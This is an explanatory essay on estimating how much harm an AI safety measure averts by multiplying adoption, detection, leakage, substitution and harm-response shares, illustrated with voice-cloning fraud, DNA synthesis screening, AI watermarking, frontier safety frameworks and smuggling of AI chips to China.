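# Estimating the harm an AI safety measure averts when its effect depends on several uncertain shares

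## What averted harm is and how the chain of shares is built

AI safety measures are laws, technical controls and research projects meant to reduce the harm that AI does or might do. For example, governments restrict exports of advanced chips, and companies train their models to refuse some requests, check who their customers are, and guard the weights (the numbers that make a model work) against theft. These measures cost money and cause inconvenience, so the people who fund them or put up with them have reason to ask how much harm the measures prevent.

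A safety measure rarely averts all of the harm it targets. Some companies ignore the rule, some misuse gets past the filter, some people buy on a grey market what they cannot buy openly, and others switch to a different tool. Part of the harm never depended on AI at all. One way to estimate the averted harm is to start with the total harm and multiply it by the fraction that remains after each of these losses. Defining exactly what each fraction is a fraction of is harder than multiplying them, and a vague definition can change the estimate by a fifth or more.

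### A difference between two forecasts

Averted harm is the harm expected without the measure minus the harm expected with it, over the same period. Before anyone adopts the measure, both numbers are forecasts. Once it is in force, people can check the second forecast by counting the harm that occurs, but they can still only estimate the harm that would have occurred without the measure. A comparison with a neighbouring country, or with the trend of earlier years, may improve that estimate.

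In an invented example, fraudsters in one country take $1,000 million a year by cloning the voice of a relative or a boss and telephoning for money. Parliament passes a rule that requires hosted voice-cloning services (companies that run the software on their own computers and sell access to it) to verify their customers and block impersonation. The following year, crime statistics show losses of $950 million. The harm the rule averted depends on what losses would have been without it, which the statistics don't show. If losses would have stayed at $1,000 million, the rule averted $50 million. If they would have risen to $1,200 million because the software keeps getting better, it averted $250 million. If the banks were about to introduce a call-back system that would have cut losses to $950 million anyway, it averted nothing.

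The services themselves will have a much handier number, the count of requests they blocked. That count is not averted harm, and it can mislead in both directions. One fraudster who rewords his request forty times produces forty blocks. Some blocks fall on comedians and film dubbers who meant no harm. Many of the real fraudsters will be using other software by the afternoon, and some would have got the money with an ordinary phone call. On the other hand, a fraudster who sees the identity check and closes the page may appear nowhere in the log, although the rule kept him out as surely as any filter. (For the purposes of the estimate he belongs with the blocked.)

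### The chain

The estimate multiplies one amount of harm by five shares:

averted harm = B × a × d × (1 − l) × (1 − u) × r

| Input | Meaning | Value in the example | Harm still in the chain, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline harm, B | the harm expected over a stated period without the measure | $1,000 million a year | 1,000 |
| Adoption, a | the share of baseline harm that passes through actors who comply because of the measure | 0.7 | 700 |
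| Detection rate, d | the share of harmful use at complying actors that the measure catches and blocks | 0.8 | 560 |
| Leakage, l | the share of blocked use that obtains the restricted thing anyway, for example by resale, smuggling or theft | 0.2 | 448 |
| Substitution, u | the share of those still kept out who reach the same end with something else, such as another model | 0.6 | 179 |
| Harm response, r | the share of harm that disappears when an actor has neither the restricted thing nor a substitute | 0.5 | 90 |

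In the example, the $300 million excluded at the adoption step passes through foreign services that ignore the rule and software that fraudsters run on their own machines. Leakage is the trade in verified accounts. Substitution occurs when a blocked fraudster moves to one of those foreign services or installs a model at home. The harm response covers fraudsters who end up without a cloned voice. Half of what they would have taken is averted, and they still get the other half by talking persuasively.

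So the rule averts about $90 million a year, or 9 per cent of the fraud, even though no single figure in the table looks very bad. Most of the money passes through services that comply, and they catch four fifths of what passes through them. The attempts they block would have brought in $560 million, more than six times what the rule averts.

Each share is a fraction of the harm left after the previous step, not of the number of people, firms or requests. If a service blocks 900 of every 1,000 impersonation attempts, but the 100 that get through account for a fifth of the money at stake, then d is 0.8, not 0.9. Companies with nine tenths of the voice-cloning market might account for only seven tenths of the fraud, because fraudsters prefer companies that don't question their customers.

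Two of the shares, the detection rate and the harm response, are both called "sensitivity" elsewhere. In medicine, a test's sensitivity is the proportion of sick people it detects, which corresponds to the detection rate. *Cost-effectiveness of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication programme*, an evaluation of a health-message service for mothers in India, describes a model that uses the percentage of deaths from a cause "sensitive to that intervention", which is closer to the harm response. The two quantities are largely unrelated. A company can measure its detection rate by sending its own filter known impersonation requests, but it can't learn from any test of the filter how much money a fraudster makes without a cloned voice. Using separate names also leaves the word "sensitivity" free for sensitivity analysis, the study of which inputs matter most to a result.

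### Why the shares multiply

Suppose we pick one dollar at random from the $1,000 million of baseline fraud. Let A be the event that the dollar passes through a service that complies because of the rule, and D the event that the service blocks the fraud attempt. Let K be the event that the fraudster fails to get hosted access some other way, S the event that he finds no substitute, and R the event that the loss then does not occur. In the chain, the dollar counts as averted by the rule only if all five events happen.

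By the definition of conditional probability, the probability of A and D together is P(A) × P(D given A). The probability of A, D and K together is that product times P(K given A and D). Two more steps of the same kind give

P(A, D, K, S, R) = P(A) × P(D | A) × P(K | A, D) × P(S | A, D, K) × P(R | A, D, K, S)

where the upright bar stands for "given". The five factors on the right are a, d, 1 − l, 1 − u and r. Multiplying by B turns the probability into dollars.

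Multiplying the shares together relies on the chain rule of probability, which holds even when the steps depend on each other, as they usually do. The common objection that the steps in such estimates are not independent therefore doesn't apply, as long as each share is conditional on the steps before it.

Suppose that half of the $560 million of blocked fraud belongs to professionals and half to amateurs. Professionals recover 40 per cent of theirs by buying verified accounts, and amateurs recover none, so leakage is 0.2 overall. That leaves $168 million of professional fraud and $280 million of amateur fraud. Through substitutes, professionals then recover 90 per cent of their remaining sum and amateurs recover 42 per cent of theirs. Together they recover $269 million of the remaining $448 million, so the substitution share is 0.6. Leakage and substitution are strongly related here, because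 the same people are good at both, but the chain still gives exactly the right answer.

The estimate goes wrong if someone measures substitution in a group other than the one that reaches the substitution step. Even an accurate survey of all the blocked fraudsters would include those who have since bought an account, and would find that substitutes could rescue 66 per cent of the money (the plain average of 90 and 42). With u at 0.66, the estimate drops from $90 million to $76 million.

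Risk modellers build chains for attacks in the same way. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, written for SaferAI, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk as the frequency with which someone starts a harmful sequence of events, times the probability that the whole sequence succeeds, times the harm that follows. They split the probability of success into steps and estimate each one assuming the earlier steps succeeded. They also warn against splitting too finely. Narrow steps are easier to estimate, but experts may each picture a different mechanism at each step, so the product of their answers may not describe any coherent scenario. That seems a good reason to stop at about five shares, even where a longer list would look more thorough.

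The chain rule gives the formula for combining the true shares, but the errors in people's estimates of those shares may still depend on each other. This matters once the inputs are ranges instead of single numbers.

### Where the form comes from

Public health researchers developed this approach decades ago because a drug or bed net that works well in a trial tends to do much less in a village. *Effective Coverage in Health Systems*, a review of the idea's history, traces it to a 1978 paper by T. Tanahashi of the World Health Organization, who divided the coverage of a health service into stages. In *The measurement iterative loop*, Tugwell, Bennett and colleagues (1985) arranged health data in a cycle that runs from the burden of an illness through its causes and the interventions against it, and back to whether the burden has fallen.

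*Applying clinical epidemiological methods to health equity* (Tugwell, de Savigny and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes efficacy, which is how well something works in ideal conditions, from community effectiveness, which is how well it works in real ones. It calculates community effectiveness explicitly, by multiplying efficacy by access, diagnostic accuracy, provider compliance and patient adherence. For example, insecticide-treated bed nets cut child mortality by 20 per cent at best. For better-off families in a poor country, the paper puts access at 75 per cent, diagnostic accuracy (correct targeting) at 95, provider compliance at 90 and adherence at 60, which lowers the reduction in mortality to 7.7 per cent. For the poorest families the reduction is 5.6 per cent, mainly because fewer of them can get a net. Tugwell and colleagues acknowledge some guesswork in these inputs and ask readers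 not to take the conclusions as empirical.

Tugwell and colleagues also state that their model assumes the factors are not highly correlated. The chain rule doesn't need this assumption when each share is conditional on the earlier steps, but they assembled their percentages from a variety of studies, and a study of who uses a net may cover different families from a study of who can obtain one. An analyst who multiplies unconditional shares needs the steps to be roughly independent. Most estimates for AI measures will probably need the same assumption for at least some of the links.

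Later work on malaria applied the method with more data. Galactionova, Tediosi and colleagues followed episodes of malarial fever through care-seeking, choice of provider, choice of drug, adherence and cure in 43 African countries (*Effective Coverage and Systems Effectiveness for Malaria Case Management*, 2015). They estimated that between 8 and 72 per cent of episodes end in a cure, depending on the country. They also cite an earlier finding that a treatment with 98 per cent efficacy was about 38 per cent effective by the time patients took it.

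The Lives Saved Tool, a computer model that health planners use to project child deaths averted, comes closest to the formula for averted harm. As Winfrey, McKinnon and Stover (2011), in *Methods used in the Lives Saved Tool (LiST)*, set it out, the proportional fall in deaths from one cause is

effectiveness × (new coverage − old coverage) ÷ (1 − effectiveness × old coverage) × affected fraction

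Oral rehydration salts, a treatment for diarrhoea, have an effectiveness of 0.93, for example. The affected fraction is 0.95, because the salts do nothing against 5 per cent of diarrhoea deaths. If coverage rises from 25 to 50 per cent, the formula gives a 28.8 per cent fall in diarrhoea deaths. The change in coverage corresponds roughly to adoption, and the affected fraction is similar to the harm response.

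The division is needed because today's death toll already reflects the quarter of children who get the salts. The definition of adoption, a, includes the words "because of the measure" for a similar reason. A voice-cloning company that verified its customers before the law existed has already lowered the baseline harm, so its verification doesn't count as an effect of the law.

The overarching assumption of the Lives Saved Tool is that death rates change only when the coverage of interventions changes (Walker, Tam and Friberg, 2013, *Overview of the Lives Saved Tool (LiST)*). A fixed baseline like this would suit voice fraud poorly, because the tools improve from one year to the next. Public health also has no close equivalent of leakage and substitution, where fraudsters respond to a new regulation by switching to another service. The nearest parallel is malaria parasites evolving resistance,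 which Galactionova and colleagues include as a factor.

### Counting one loss twice

If a fraudster whom the service has turned away buys a verified account from a reseller, the definitions above count this as leakage, because he still gets the restricted service. It could also be mistaken for substitution, because he found another way to clone a voice. An analyst might therefore measure substitution as the share of blocked fraud that was carried out by any other means, including resold accounts. In the example, $112 million gets through on resold accounts and $269 million by other software, which together make 68 per cent of the $560 million. An analyst who enters 0.68 for u and keeps l at 0.2 subtracts the resold accounts twice, which lowers the estimate from $90 million to $72 million.

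It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and leave something out of both shares. For example, if one person estimates leakage thinking only of stolen passwords, and a colleague estimates substitution thinking only of rival software, neither share includes resold accounts. If there were also almost no stolen passwords, the estimate rises to $112 million.

Adoption and substitution can overlap too. Fraud that already passed through a foreign service before the rule falls outside a, while fraud that moves there after a block counts under u. Someone who lowers a because they expect that move, and then includes it in u as well, counts the same fraud twice.

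A third overlap comes from the word "baseline", which Murray and colleagues use for the risk with negligible or no use of AI. They call the risk AI adds the marginal risk. In the chain for averted harm, B is all the harm expected without the measure, including fraud that would happen without a cloned voice, and r removes that part at the end. An analyst who starts from the harm AI adds, say $500 million, and still multiplies by an r of 0.5 gets $45 million, half the correct figure.

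For this reason, Murray and colleagues avoid steps whose ways of failing repeat those of an earlier step. An analyst can do the same for a safety measure by listing every way around it that anyone can think of and assigning each to exactly one share before estimating anything. Resold accounts and stolen passwords belong under leakage, a model on the fraudster's own laptop under substitution, and a talented mimic who uses no software under the harm response.

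### When a product is the wrong form

Multiplication suits events that must all happen. Where any one of several events is enough, it gives nonsense. Suppose a fraudster who is still kept out can turn to a model on his own machine, which works for him with probability 0.5, or to a foreign service, which works with probability 0.2. Multiplying gives a substitution share of 0.1, lower than either route alone. Adding gives 0.7, which counts twice the people who could use both. Murray and colleagues instead multiply the chances of failure:

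P(at least one route works) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₙ)

Here that is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, the value of u in the example.

Unlike the chain, this formula requires the routes to be independent. With the same success rates for each route, u is 0.5 if everyone who could use the foreign service could also run a model at home, and 0.7 if no one could do both. Averted harm is $112 million in the first case and $67 million in the second, and partial overlap gives a figure in between. When routes share a step, Murray and colleagues estimate that step directly. They also acknowledge that their models leave out some paths. Leaving out a route underestimates substitution and so overestimates the harm the measure averts.

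When each person takes only one of several routes, the routes' effects can be averaged. For patients who choose between a clinic and a street vendor, Galactionova and colleagues work out each provider's cure rate and weight it by the share of patients who go there. The same method helps with poor substitutes. In the chain, none of the $269 million that moves to other software counts as averted. If the other software is a little worse and fraudsters who use it take 10 per cent less, the rule averts a further $27 million, and the total rises from $90 million to about $116 million.

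When several measures act against the same harm, the alternative-routes formula gives their combined effect if the probabilities are replaced with the share each measure would avert on its own. Winfrey and colleagues combine rehydration salts, which cut diarrhoea deaths by 28.8 per cent, with zinc tablets, which cut them by 25 per cent, and get 46.6 per cent. Adding the two would give 53.8 per cent, which is too high because, as Walker and colleagues explain, each intervention acts only on the deaths that remain after the one before. Similarly, if the banks' call-back system would avert 30 per cent of voice fraud on its own, it and the verification rule together would avert $363 million, not the $390 million that adding would give. This assumes that the call-back system works as well on the fraud that remains after the rule as on all voice fraud. If the fraudsters who get round the rule are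 also the ones who can talk their way past a call-back, the total will be lower.

The order in which the measures are counted doesn't change the total harm averted, but it does change how much credit each measure gets. The verification rule averts $90 million if it is counted first, but only $63 million if it is counted after the call-backs. Winfrey and colleagues, by convention, credit preventive measures before curative ones. AI measures have no such convention, so if two agencies each claim the larger figure for their own measure, together they will claim more than the country saved.

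The shares can also change together when a measure expands. In the Lives Saved Tool, raising measles vaccination from 75 to 97 per cent would cut deaths by 51.6 per cent through direct protection alone. Winfrey and colleagues put the total reduction at 100 per cent because, in the model, transmission stops above 95 per cent coverage, which protects the unvaccinated too. Something somewhat similar might happen with voice cloning. If foreign services joined the rule and adoption rose from 0.7 to 0.9, the estimate would be $115 million with everything else unchanged. But some of the blocked fraudsters had been going to those services. Closing that route would lower u from 0.6 to 0.5 and raise the estimate to $144 million.

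## Adoption and detection

Published adoption figures usually count companies or sales, because researchers can look those up. The estimate requires the share of harm that adopters account for, which can be much smaller than their share of companies or sales.

### Firms, sales and harm

The counts can diverge widely for companies that make DNA to order. A laboratory sends one of these companies a genetic sequence and receives the DNA by post. The same service could supply material for a dangerous virus, so biosecurity specialists want every such company to screen orders by checking the sequence and the customer before shipping. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, argues that screening matters more as AI helps more people do advanced biology.

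*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports that the 36 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol, make up about 80 per cent of the global market. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have publicly identifiable screening. Both figures can be right, since the first measures volume and the second counts firms, some of which may screen without advertising it.

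Neither figure measures harm. Someone who wants DNA for a weapon has a reason to avoid the companies that check, however large they are, and fraudsters have the same reason to avoid a strict voice-cloning service.

Suppose that services with 80 per cent of the voice-cloning market comply with the rule. Amateurs cause half of the fraud and choose a service as any other customer would, so 80 per cent of their fraud passes through complying services. Professionals cause the other half and look for services that ask no questions, so only 20 per cent of theirs does. Adoption is then

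a = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

With the other shares as before, the rule averts $64 million of harm a year. An analyst who uses the market share of 0.8 as the adoption share gets $102 million. If professionals cause nine tenths of the fraud instead of half, adoption falls to 0.26 and the averted harm falls to $33 million, even though the complying services still have 80 per cent of the market.

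These figures describe which companies fraudsters would choose without the rule, since those who move because of it are subtracted in a later step. Even without the rule, fraudsters would probably favor some companies over others, because the companies that comply readily tend to be those that already asked for a bank card and kept records.

The best evidence for the weights would be police files that record which service each fraudster used. Voice fraud is common enough for such files to exist. For DNA, IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, so an analyst has to assume how a bad actor would choose a supplier. If he would choose as ordinary customers do, market share is a fair estimate of adoption. If he would pick a name at random from a directory, the share of firms is better. If he would search for a company that doesn't screen, and could recognise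 one, the effective adoption rate may be close to zero, however high either share is.

### When bad actors can't tell who complies

IFP disagrees with the common objection that one careless DNA company makes the other companies' screening useless. It argues that a buyer who can't tell which companies screen has to risk an investigation or give up. It compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had it. The analogy is imperfect because a DNA customer, unlike a car thief, can read a company's website and ask about its procedures.

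IFP also describes a model, built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, that follows a bad actor through repeated attempts to buy DNA. At each attempt he may lose his nerve, find a company that doesn't screen, get past one that does, or fail and try again. A company that catches him may report him to the police. In this model, raising the share of companies that screen from 10 to 20 per cent achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows rapidly once the share passes 50 or 60 per cent. IFP recommends a target of 80 per cent of companies.

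A much simpler calculation gives a curve of the same shape. It assumes that the buyer picks companies at random and gives up after three failed orders, and that companies that screen stop 90 per cent of harmful orders. The chance that one order fails is then 0.9 times the share of companies that screen, and the chance that all three fail is the cube of that.

| Companies that screen | One order fails | Three orders in a row fail |
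|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 18% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 45% | 9% |
| 60% | 54% | 16% |
| 80% | 72% | 37% |
| 100% | 90% | 73% |

Even at 80 per cent coverage, this buyer succeeds 63 per cent of the time, and a more persistent buyer would succeed more often. Most of the protection that IFP expects at that level would therefore have to come from people never trying or from the police catching them, and the probabilities of both are assumptions. If the buyer can identify a company that doesn't screen, the last column is zero until coverage reaches 100 per cent. IFP therefore opposes public lists of the companies that screen, even though such lists would reward those companies commercially.

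The curve also means that a result at one level of coverage can't be scaled proportionally to another. If people retry, doubling adoption from 10 to 20 per cent has a very different effect from doubling it from 40 to 80 per cent. The model already accounts for buyers who move from one company to another, so subtracting them from its figures at a later step would count them twice.

### New and existing compliance

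Adoption excludes companies that would have complied anyway. Suppose, in a variation on the voice-cloning example, that $200 million of the $300 million left out at the adoption step is fraud missed by services that already verified their customers before Parliament acted. An inspector visiting after the rule takes effect will find that services carrying 90 per cent of the baseline harm comply, but only 70 percentage points of that compliance are new. Entering 0.9 for a gives an estimate of $115 million in averted harm instead of $90 million.

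An analyst might also correct for the early services twice. The baseline of $1,000 million comes from crime statistics, which already reflect whatever those services prevented. If the analyst cuts the baseline to $800 million to account for them and then also multiplies by 0.7, the estimate is $72 million. Starting from $800 million requires an adoption share of 0.875, because the newly complying services account for $700 million of the $800 million.

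The same mistake is harder to spot when the figures come from a survey of services. Suppose ten services would each carry $100 million of fraud without checks. Two already check and stop 80 per cent of it, so they carry $20 million each, and the baseline is $840 million. After the rule, seven more start checking, which raises the share of services that check from 20 to 90 per cent. Those seven carry $700 million of the $840 million baseline, so adoption, a, is 0.83. The mistake would be to use 0.7, the rise in the share of services.

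Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can recognise it. Separating new compliance from old requires a measurement from before that date, which *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) provides for images. The researchers made at least two images with each of 50 widely used image generators, ran detection tools on the images, and read the documentation and any public code. They found machine-readable marks in 19 systems (38 per cent), five of which marked only some of their images. Eight out of ten companies that run their own model in their own product marked images, compared with three out of fifteen apps that put their own brand on someone else's model. Only four systems added a visible label that users couldn't switch off or pay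 to remove.

The 38 per cent is a share of systems, with ChatGPT and a little-known phone app counting once each, so the share of images with a mark was probably higher. The share of harmful images with a mark may have been lower, if people who want to deceive prefer little-known apps. The survey still helps set an upper limit on the law's effect on adoption. If a later survey of the same systems found 90 per cent, the law could account for at most 52 of those 90 points, unless some companies had started marking images early because they expected the law.

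Text watermarks show how hard it is to tell whether a company would have complied without the law. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Google has watermarked the text of its Gemini products since 2024. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would watermark text from every Claude model released after the new duty began. OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it. Anthropic's watermark looks like an effect of the law, but Google seems to have been complying already, though the EU adopted the law in the same year and Google may have been preparing for it. About 190 organisations have signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI content, but that total includes both companies that changed what they do and companies that didn't need to.

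Generators that were on the EU market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, according to *Watermarking* (2026). A survey in the autumn of 2026 would therefore understate the rule's eventual effect.

### Promises and declarations

AI developers have also made voluntary safety commitments, which are harder to turn into an adoption share. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve developers published frameworks that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

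These are scores for the documents of twelve firms, not measures of volume or harm. Entering 0.18 for a would be a mistake, because a developer may do more or less than it has written down. Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its commitments, since many of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Forecasts that ask experts to assume a safeguard is in force don't address this difficulty.

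Companies can also withdraw their commitments. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's policy once listed cyber attacks as a danger for which it would set a threshold later, but version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the category without setting one. An adoption share has to hold over the whole period the baseline covers, so a commitment that the company may withdraw partway through should get less than full weight.

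Developers can adopt some safeguards without others, so the adoption share for one is a poor guide to the share for another. In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that published the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), compared its members' frameworks. All of them mentioned training models to refuse harmful requests and automatically monitoring inputs and outputs. Only some mentioned releasing a model in stages, and the Forum still classed checking users' identities as experimental or proposed.

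Developers acknowledge that one company's safeguards cover only part of the harm. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind as saying that its framework protects society only if other relevant organisations provide similar protection. The Frontier Model Forum warns that safeguards may become obsolete if other developers train equally capable models without them.

Governments have sometimes accepted a company's own declaration as proof of adoption. A 2024 United States framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from providers that declared they screened (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). The responsible agencies had not produced the tests for checking those declarations when President Trump rescinded the underlying order in January 2025, and a further order that year revoked the requirement.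 According to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, there is still no agreed way to verify screening, and companies that screen properly bear the cost and risk losing customers to those that don't.

The buyers covered by that requirement are also an unlikely source of harm, because few people planning an attack would apply for a federal research grant. The rule could still have reduced harm by changing how sellers treat other buyers, and there is a little evidence that it changed sellers' practices. IFP mentions a provider in Germany that began using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. This counts fully as new compliance, even though the rule didn't apply in Germany, and a survey of American companies would have missed it.

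### Measuring detection

When a company tests its safeguard with requests it knows to be harmful, it should weight each request by its potential harm. Otherwise, a large number of trivial cases will dominate the result.

The test should also cover the whole procedure, because an employee at a DNA company may approve an order after a brief exchange of emails even when the software has correctly flagged a dangerous sequence. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes tests in which people with different kinds of customer profile place orders that carry different levels of risk, and observe how each provider handles the sequence, the customer and any follow-up. EBRC, an American consortium for engineering biology, planned these tests for 2024 and 2025. The results are not public because, according to IFP, whose contributors worked on one of the studies, publication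 would show bad actors which providers to order from.

Realistic tests are expensive, so evaluators often run very few, which leaves the rate very uncertain. If a safeguard blocks 2 attempts out of 10, the measured rate is 0.2, but the 95 per cent confidence interval (by the exact binomial method) runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.56. In the voice-cloning example, that range corresponds to averting between $3 million and $62 million a year. With 20 blocks in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to between 0.13 and 0.29. Even a safeguard that stops all ten attempts in a test could have a true rate of 0.7.

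More trials of the same kind won't solve the other problem, which is that a fixed test set doesn't show how people adapt to refusals. Testers usually write their requests in advance, and the developer may have tuned the safeguard on similar ones. A fraudster who is refused tries something else. Suppose a filter blocks 80 per cent of requests and each fraudster makes five attempts. If the attempts were independent, all five would fail only 33 per cent of the time, and the averted harm would drop from $90 million to $37 million. In practice they aren't independent, because a filter that recognises what a request is for will also stop most rewordings of it. A service that closes accounts after repeated refusals also limits the number of attempts. The chain should use the share of harm stopped when people with a goal have made as many attempts as they care to, which can't be derived from a pass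 rate on single requests.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) offers a rare comparison of how social media platforms label AI-generated content in a controlled test and in public posts. On 21 September 2026, the researchers uploaded 17 images and videos from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, as far as each platform's format allowed. Fifteen of the 17 files carried marks that standard tools could read. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61 per cent) as AI-generated. The researchers also collected 10,722 public posts and examined 500 of them by hand. Among posts found by searching for subjects such as war, floods and elections, they identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33 per cent) had a label.

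The gap probably reflects adaptation in part, since people who post deepfakes about a war have more reason to remove the marks than researchers testing a platform do. The confidence intervals are wide, at about 0.47 to 0.73 for the uploads and 0.19 to 0.49 for the deepfakes, and the first should be wider still because the same few files went to several platforms. Some of the 14 labels may have come from the people who posted the videos, which would put the platforms' own detection rate below 33 per cent. But platforms may also have caught and deleted other deepfakes before anyone could collect them, which would raise the rate. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed.

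Both rates count posts, regardless of their reach. The median deepfake in the whole sample had 160,000 views, but the average was 8 million, so a handful of videos accounted for most of the views. If the platforms failed to label those videos, the share of views that came with a label could be far below 33 per cent. Neither posts nor views measure harm. Even a rate weighted by views would only be an upper limit on d, because a label doesn't block a video and some viewers will believe a labelled video anyway.

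A test can also measure adoption and detection together, which is easy to miss. In a 2024 study that Epstein and colleagues cite, 36 of 38 DNA providers filled the researchers' test orders. The industry consortium objected to the study, though IFP reports that unpublished tests support the general conclusion that screening across the industry is inadequate. The two refusals give a rate of 5 per cent, with an interval from about 1 to 18 per cent. But some of the companies that shipped the order may not have screened it, while others screened it and let it through. The 5 per cent therefore corresponds to adoption times detection (a × d), with every firm counted equally. An analyst who treats it as d and multiplies it by a separate adoption share discounts twice for the companies that don't screen.

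Outsiders can't yet measure the detection rate of the text watermarks in use. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of Google's method, on which Anthropic also bases its own, using two models that anyone can download. Detection on code was close to chance, because code leaves a model few equally good choices of the next word and the watermark is a pattern in those choices. Google and Anthropic have not disclosed how strongly they apply the watermark or how they set their detectors, so a rate from the public version may not hold for Gemini or Claude. Until they do, an estimate needs a wide range of d for text and a separate, much lower range for code.

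## Leakage and substitution

The American ban on selling advanced AI chips to China is the best-studied case of leakage (l) and substitution (u), because researchers have estimated both. A restricted chip smuggled from Hong Kong to Shenzhen counts as leakage, and a chip that a Chinese company makes to replace a restricted one counts as substitution.

Better export enforcement reduces leakage but not substitution by Chinese factories. Smugglers can deliver chips within weeks, while a domestic chip industry takes years to build.

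### Counting smuggled chips

Smugglers don't publish their sales, so every estimate of chip smuggling extrapolates from known cases. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that about 140,000 restricted chips reached China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It splits two smuggling routes into factors, such as the number of vendors and the chips each vendor sells in a year, and bases its estimate of each factor on press reports. Grunewald and Fist also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s (a leading AI chip from Nvidia), though some listings were probably fake.

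In October 2023, the same two researchers gave even odds that a concerted smuggling effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate is eleven times that. Neither figure is a count, but the difference shows how much an informed estimate of leakage can change in under two years.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates the number of chips smuggled into China by counting both those diverted from the legal supply chain and those resold in China. The two counts should roughly agree because every smuggled chip has to be diverted and then resold.

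For diversion, Epoch AI added up the chips alleged in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The total was almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that could do the same work. Epoch AI then lowered this total for false or overstated allegations and raised it for undiscovered smuggling. For resale, it multiplied the number of vendors by the chips each sells and added a margin for buyers who arrange their own imports. The diversion estimate had a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the resale estimate had a median of 700,000. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

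The table compares these results with those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria at the newsletter ChinaTalk, using the figures Epoch AI gives for all three. Brackets show 90 per cent intervals.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100-equivalents by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
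| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its resale calculation from CNAS too. The diversion estimate is the more independent evidence, and it depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling ever becomes public. Epoch AI put this between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. For a given set of exposed cases, the low end implies eight times as much smuggling as the high end. (Epoch AI calls this share a detection rate as well, but it has nothing to do with d. Exposing a smuggler a year later doesn't block the chips he has already delivered.)

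A later estimate is much higher. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*, the research firm SemiAnalysis believes that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts has reached China. Tom's Hardware converts this to 1.5 million chips if all were the newer B200 model, or 2.1 million if all were the older H200. Either number would exceed the top of Epoch AI's range, though SemiAnalysis's estimate covers most of another year of smuggling. SemiAnalysis has not explained how it converts chips to watts. If its figure includes cooling and the rest of each server, the number of chips would be lower.

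Chinese companies also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, which American rules generally permit. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A company that rents a chip it could not buy still gets to use it, so rental fits better under leakage, even though nobody breaks the law. An analyst could reasonably count it as substitution instead, as long as it isn't counted under both.

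### What the smuggled chips are a share of

In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, an Nvidia spokesperson puts diversion at less than half of one per cent in recent court cases and calls it "a drop in the bucket". Nvidia has an obvious interest in a small number, and court cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors have found. But much of the disagreement is about what to compare the smuggled chips with. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they amount to about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and about a third of China's.

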